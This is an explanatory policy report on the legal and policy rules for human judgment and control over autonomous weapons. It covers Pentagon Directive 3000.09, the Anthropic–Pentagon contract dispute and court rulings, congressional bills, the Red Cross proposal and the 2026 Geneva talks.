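After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement, but no treaty or US statute sets how much is required. Most specific rules about the human role are either proposals or policies that a government can change on its own.

| Rule | Status | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| The law of war | Binding | Attackers must meet the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, but no rule fixes when a person must decide |
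| US reporting laws | Binding on the Pentagon | Officials must tell Congress about changes to the policy, waivers and approved weapons |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| The US nuclear commitment | Policy | A human in the loop |
| Committee bills for fiscal year 2027 | Proposed in mid-2026 | Supervision, a way to intervene, and records of how the weapon chose its targets |
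| The Red Cross position | Proposed | No autonomous attacks on people, and strict limits on other autonomous weapons |
| The Geneva instrument | Unwritten, with its legal force undecided | Undecided |

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but the weapon can then operate by itself. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon.

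In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The text does not support this, since it defines autonomous weapons as ones that need no further intervention by an operator and sets up a procedure for approving them. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy. The official may have meant that somebody always decides to use the weapon, but that standard would also count the crew that launches a V2U as being in the loop.

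The approval procedure has two stages. Before formal development, a weapon needs the approval of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest US military officer. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an "urgent military need". Semi-autonomous weapons and supervised missile defences do not need the review.

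An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Scharre considers this requirement, added in 2023, particularly consequential. It fits the evidence that recognition software can fail when conditions change, but its effect depends largely on what counts as a substantial change. A drone maker that updates its software every two weeks could make a large change in 20 small steps, none of which would seem to need a review.

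The 2012 directive limited only how long a weapon could take to complete its engagements. The 2023 text adds a limit on area, so Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". But both limits depend on what the commander and operator intend, and the directive sets no maximum number of hours or square kilometres. A weapon that searches a large area for ten hours could therefore comply if its commander wanted a ten-hour search. By the end of that search, civilians may well have entered an area that was empty at launch.

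The directive also leaves open how reliable a weapon must be. In 2012 it required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, but since 2023 these measures need only "provide sufficient confidence". Scharre calls this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no test can guarantee how software will behave against an enemy trying to fool it. The research and engineering chief must oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A good threshold could supply the number that the law of war lacks, at least for a weapon's average performance in tested conditions.

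AI in these weapons must also follow the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, one of which requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A sailor can do this with a ship's gun, but a drone without a radio link would have to detect its own error and stop itself. This is difficult because software can assign high confidence to a wrong output.

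Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly officials apply these rules. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. According to Just Security, there is no known report that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no known direct statement by the Pentagon that it has not. The public therefore cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

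### Nuclear weapons

The United States has made a firmer promise about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing", the promise also covers the warnings and assessments that reach the president. It would defeat the promise's purpose, though not break its wording, if a person approved a computer's false report of an attack without checking it.

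This commitment is a policy, so a later administration can withdraw it. The Biden administration repeated it in guidance that accompanied its 2024 national security memorandum on AI. In June 2026 the White House rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance". The rescission removed one written version of the commitment, but that alone does not mean the government has abandoned it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

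In early 2026 a contract dispute set off wide public debate about the directive. The previous July, the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a later court opinion. In January Hegseth directed the Department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

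Amodei objected to the weapons use on grounds of reliability. He granted that autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence, but said that today's "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes him. Better models could overcome this objection, but not the objection from dignity. Amodei's objection leaves open how low the error rate would have to be, and for which targets.

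The Pentagon wanted to use AI models for "all lawful purposes". The official who spoke to NOTUS in June gave the general principle behind this position, that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully lies with the operator and the chain of command, not "within the software itself". Anthropic doubted that the model could be trusted with a weapon, and officials reportedly feared that the company might try to restrict uses it disapproved of. The Pentagon doubted that it could count on the model, or its maker, during an operation, and argued in court that Claude was a risk to its supply chain.

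Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing more about what the contract should permit than about a known weapon, since the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. If Amodei was right about reliability, a weapon that ran on Claude should have failed the directive's tests, so the Pentagon could reasonably call the contract term unnecessary. Anthropic could reply that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive but cannot change a contract without Anthropic's agreement. That argument became stronger in June, when the president ordered a rewrite of the directive.

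After Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. He used two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, so two courts could reach opposite results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one designation was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

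On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the Department's argument that Claude's built-in restrictions and the open contract dispute gave it reason to doubt that it could rely on the model in military operations. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. A Pentagon spokesman said the ruling "completely validates" the Department's position, while Anthropic pointed to its victory in the other case.

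Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request still seemed to be pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. The case is about when the government may exclude a supplier, so it will not settle whether software may select targets.

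### The revision ordered in June 2026

The presidential memorandum of June 5 allowed 90 days for updating Directive 3000.09, and that period ended on September 3. The update must take account of rapid changes in AI, respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy. That policy requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block the use of an AI system the military depends on. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but these requirements would give the Pentagon the advantage in any dispute like the one with Anthropic.

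The White House does not mention human judgment over the use of force in the memorandum. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". The Pentagon could cite that definition to justify keeping a human supervisor for every weapon, or it could decide that software monitoring other software is enough.

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) was concerned about any change that shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive under President Biden, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That is a good reason to expect the military to avoid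 weapons that miss their targets or hit its own troops, but a weaker reason to expect care about civilians, since a weapon can be very useful to an army while wrongly killing people on the other side.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest public version, though an unpublished revision could exist. An analyst told Small Wars Journal that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise such directives without approval from Congress.

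On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to expand the Pentagon's use of these weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want it to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and describe its mission as rapidly building and sustaining cheap uncrewed forces. Many of those forces may be remotely controlled, but the command will have strong reasons to want a fast approval procedure for the rest.

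### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress has so far legislated more on reporting than on human control. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2024, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. The 2025 act requires annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress whenever it waives the directive's review. Some members of Congress should therefore learn of a change to the directive even if the Pentagon doesn't announce it publicly, but none of these laws prevents the Pentagon from removing the requirement for human judgment.

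The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to go further in its draft of the 2027 defence act, which it finished on June 10, 2026. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review into law, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes. It would also require weapons to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
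- include a way to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safes that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate data
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

If lawmakers mean the second item literally, it would be the most demanding rule in the bill, because nobody can intervene when a drone searches for targets without a radio link. Yet the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, many of which are attractive because jamming cannot stop them. The rule would change little if a timer that ends the search counts as a method of termination, but it would keep people on the loop if it means that a person must be able to stop the weapon at any moment.

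The record-keeping rule would be useful under either reading. After the strike on the school in Minab, the public could not find out who or what had first listed the building as a target. The bill would also create a central record of failures and near misses, which seldom lead to a public inquiry. However, the office that would have to check whether the weapons work in realistic conditions faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

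The bill would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban would be harder to undo than a policy but narrower than the 2022 promise, because it does not cover the information behind the decision. The bill also omits a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed separately.

The House Armed Services Committee's version would instead direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive currently covers only weapons. Software such as Maven can therefore recommend a building for attack without the review that a small autonomous drone would need, even if the software leads to far more strikes than the drone does. The House proposal would address that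 gap, which is more relevant to the evidence from Iran than any rule about the final second of an attack.

Both texts came from committees. They bind nobody unless the two chambers agree on a common version and it becomes law.

### Judgment and control

Outside the United States, supporters of new rules more often ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 popularised in 2013. According to Just Security, neither this term nor "appropriate levels of human judgment" has an agreed definition. In 2016 American diplomats at the UN defended the vagueness of their own term, arguing that the right amount of judgment depends on the circumstances.

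The two terms still emphasise different things. Suppose a commander studies a stretch of desert for a day, confirms that the only vehicles there are enemy tanks, and sends a drone with no radio link to search it for half an hour. The commander has exercised considerable judgment, but it is debatable whether anyone has meaningful control, since nobody can stop the drone if a bus arrives. If an operator instead has 20 seconds to approve an attack on a man whom software has flagged, the operator has complete control over whether the weapon fires but may have no basis for judging who the man is.

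A rule that requires only human judgment can allow an attack that nobody is able to stop, and an operator can satisfy a rule that requires only human control by merely clicking a button. A useful standard would need to cover both what a person knows when deciding and what the person can still change afterwards. It would also need to indicate how much of each is enough, because requiring both judgment and control leaves both terms vague.

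### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed rules that depend less on a definition of control. In a position it published in 2021, it recommended that states ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that people design or use to attack human beings. For the rest, it proposed four kinds of limit:

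- on targets, such as allowing only objects that are military by nature
- on the duration, area and scale of use
- on situations, such as allowing use only where no civilians are present
- on the relationship between people and the weapon, so that a person can supervise it and intervene or switch it off in time.

The table compares this proposal with the American directive. In each case the attack would also have to comply with the law of war.

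| Case | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A supervised ship's gun fires at incoming missiles | Allowed without senior review | Allowed within limits |
| A drone searches empty desert for tanks for half an hour | Allowed after senior review | Allowed if a person can still intervene |
| The same drone searches a town | Possible after senior review | Probably ruled out, because civilians are present |
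| A drone selects and attacks soldiers in a trench, with no civilians nearby | Possible after senior review | Banned |
| An operator takes 20 seconds to approve an attack on a man whom software has flagged | Semi-autonomous, so exempt from senior review | Outside the proposal, because a person makes the engagement decision |

The proposal matches the evidence on target recognition fairly well. Its ban on attacking people covers even the trench, where accuracy is less of a problem, but a simple ban is easier to teach and verify than one with an exception for empty battlefields. The other ban is harder to apply because all recognition software makes some errors its users cannot foresee, so states would have to agree on how much unpredictability is too much.

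The last row shows the largest gap. An army could comply with the proposed treaty while its officers hurriedly approved thousands of mistaken recommendations. The law of war already forbids careless approvals, but a treaty covering only autonomous weapons would add nothing to that prohibition.

### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. It has five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto.

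A group of government experts prepares the discussions. A 2025 draft by the group combined the two rival standards in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2026 the group agreed on a report with a "set of elements" for a possible instrument. Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks and openly favours a treaty, called the report heavily watered down and wrote that the United States and Russia had weakened the text.

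In October seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, then suggested a slower timetable ending in 2028. On October 29, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) treats as evidence of broad support for international controls.

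The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from November 16. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened the proposed mandate line by line on the last night. They changed "protocol" to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the experts' task in the draft was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of these words, and its chief delegate was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the prohibitions from the text.

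The conference therefore gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The experts have two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate and again asked for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". After more than ten years of discussion, the experts now have to produce a text, but any state can still block it because they decide by consensus.

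Jurist reported that the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate prohibitions. In 2023 the United States had issued a non-binding declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by late 2024. It argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can make strikes on military objectives more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. This is plausible for some weapons, but it doesn't count against a treaty that would allow those weapons and forbid others.

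Russia contended that the existing law of war already governs autonomous weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Supporters of a treaty replied that states did not write that law with automated targeting decisions in mind. Russia is right that the law applies, since it binds a commander who sends a drone into a crowded market, whatever software the drone carries. But a new instrument could settle questions that existing law leaves open, including how reliable the software must be, how long it may search, and whether someone must be able to stop it.

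The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. They could negotiate outside the convention, as other groups of states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would remove the veto, but the resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The United States and Russia joined neither of those earlier treaties, and they would have little reason to join one on autonomous weapons after resisting even a mandate to negotiate it.
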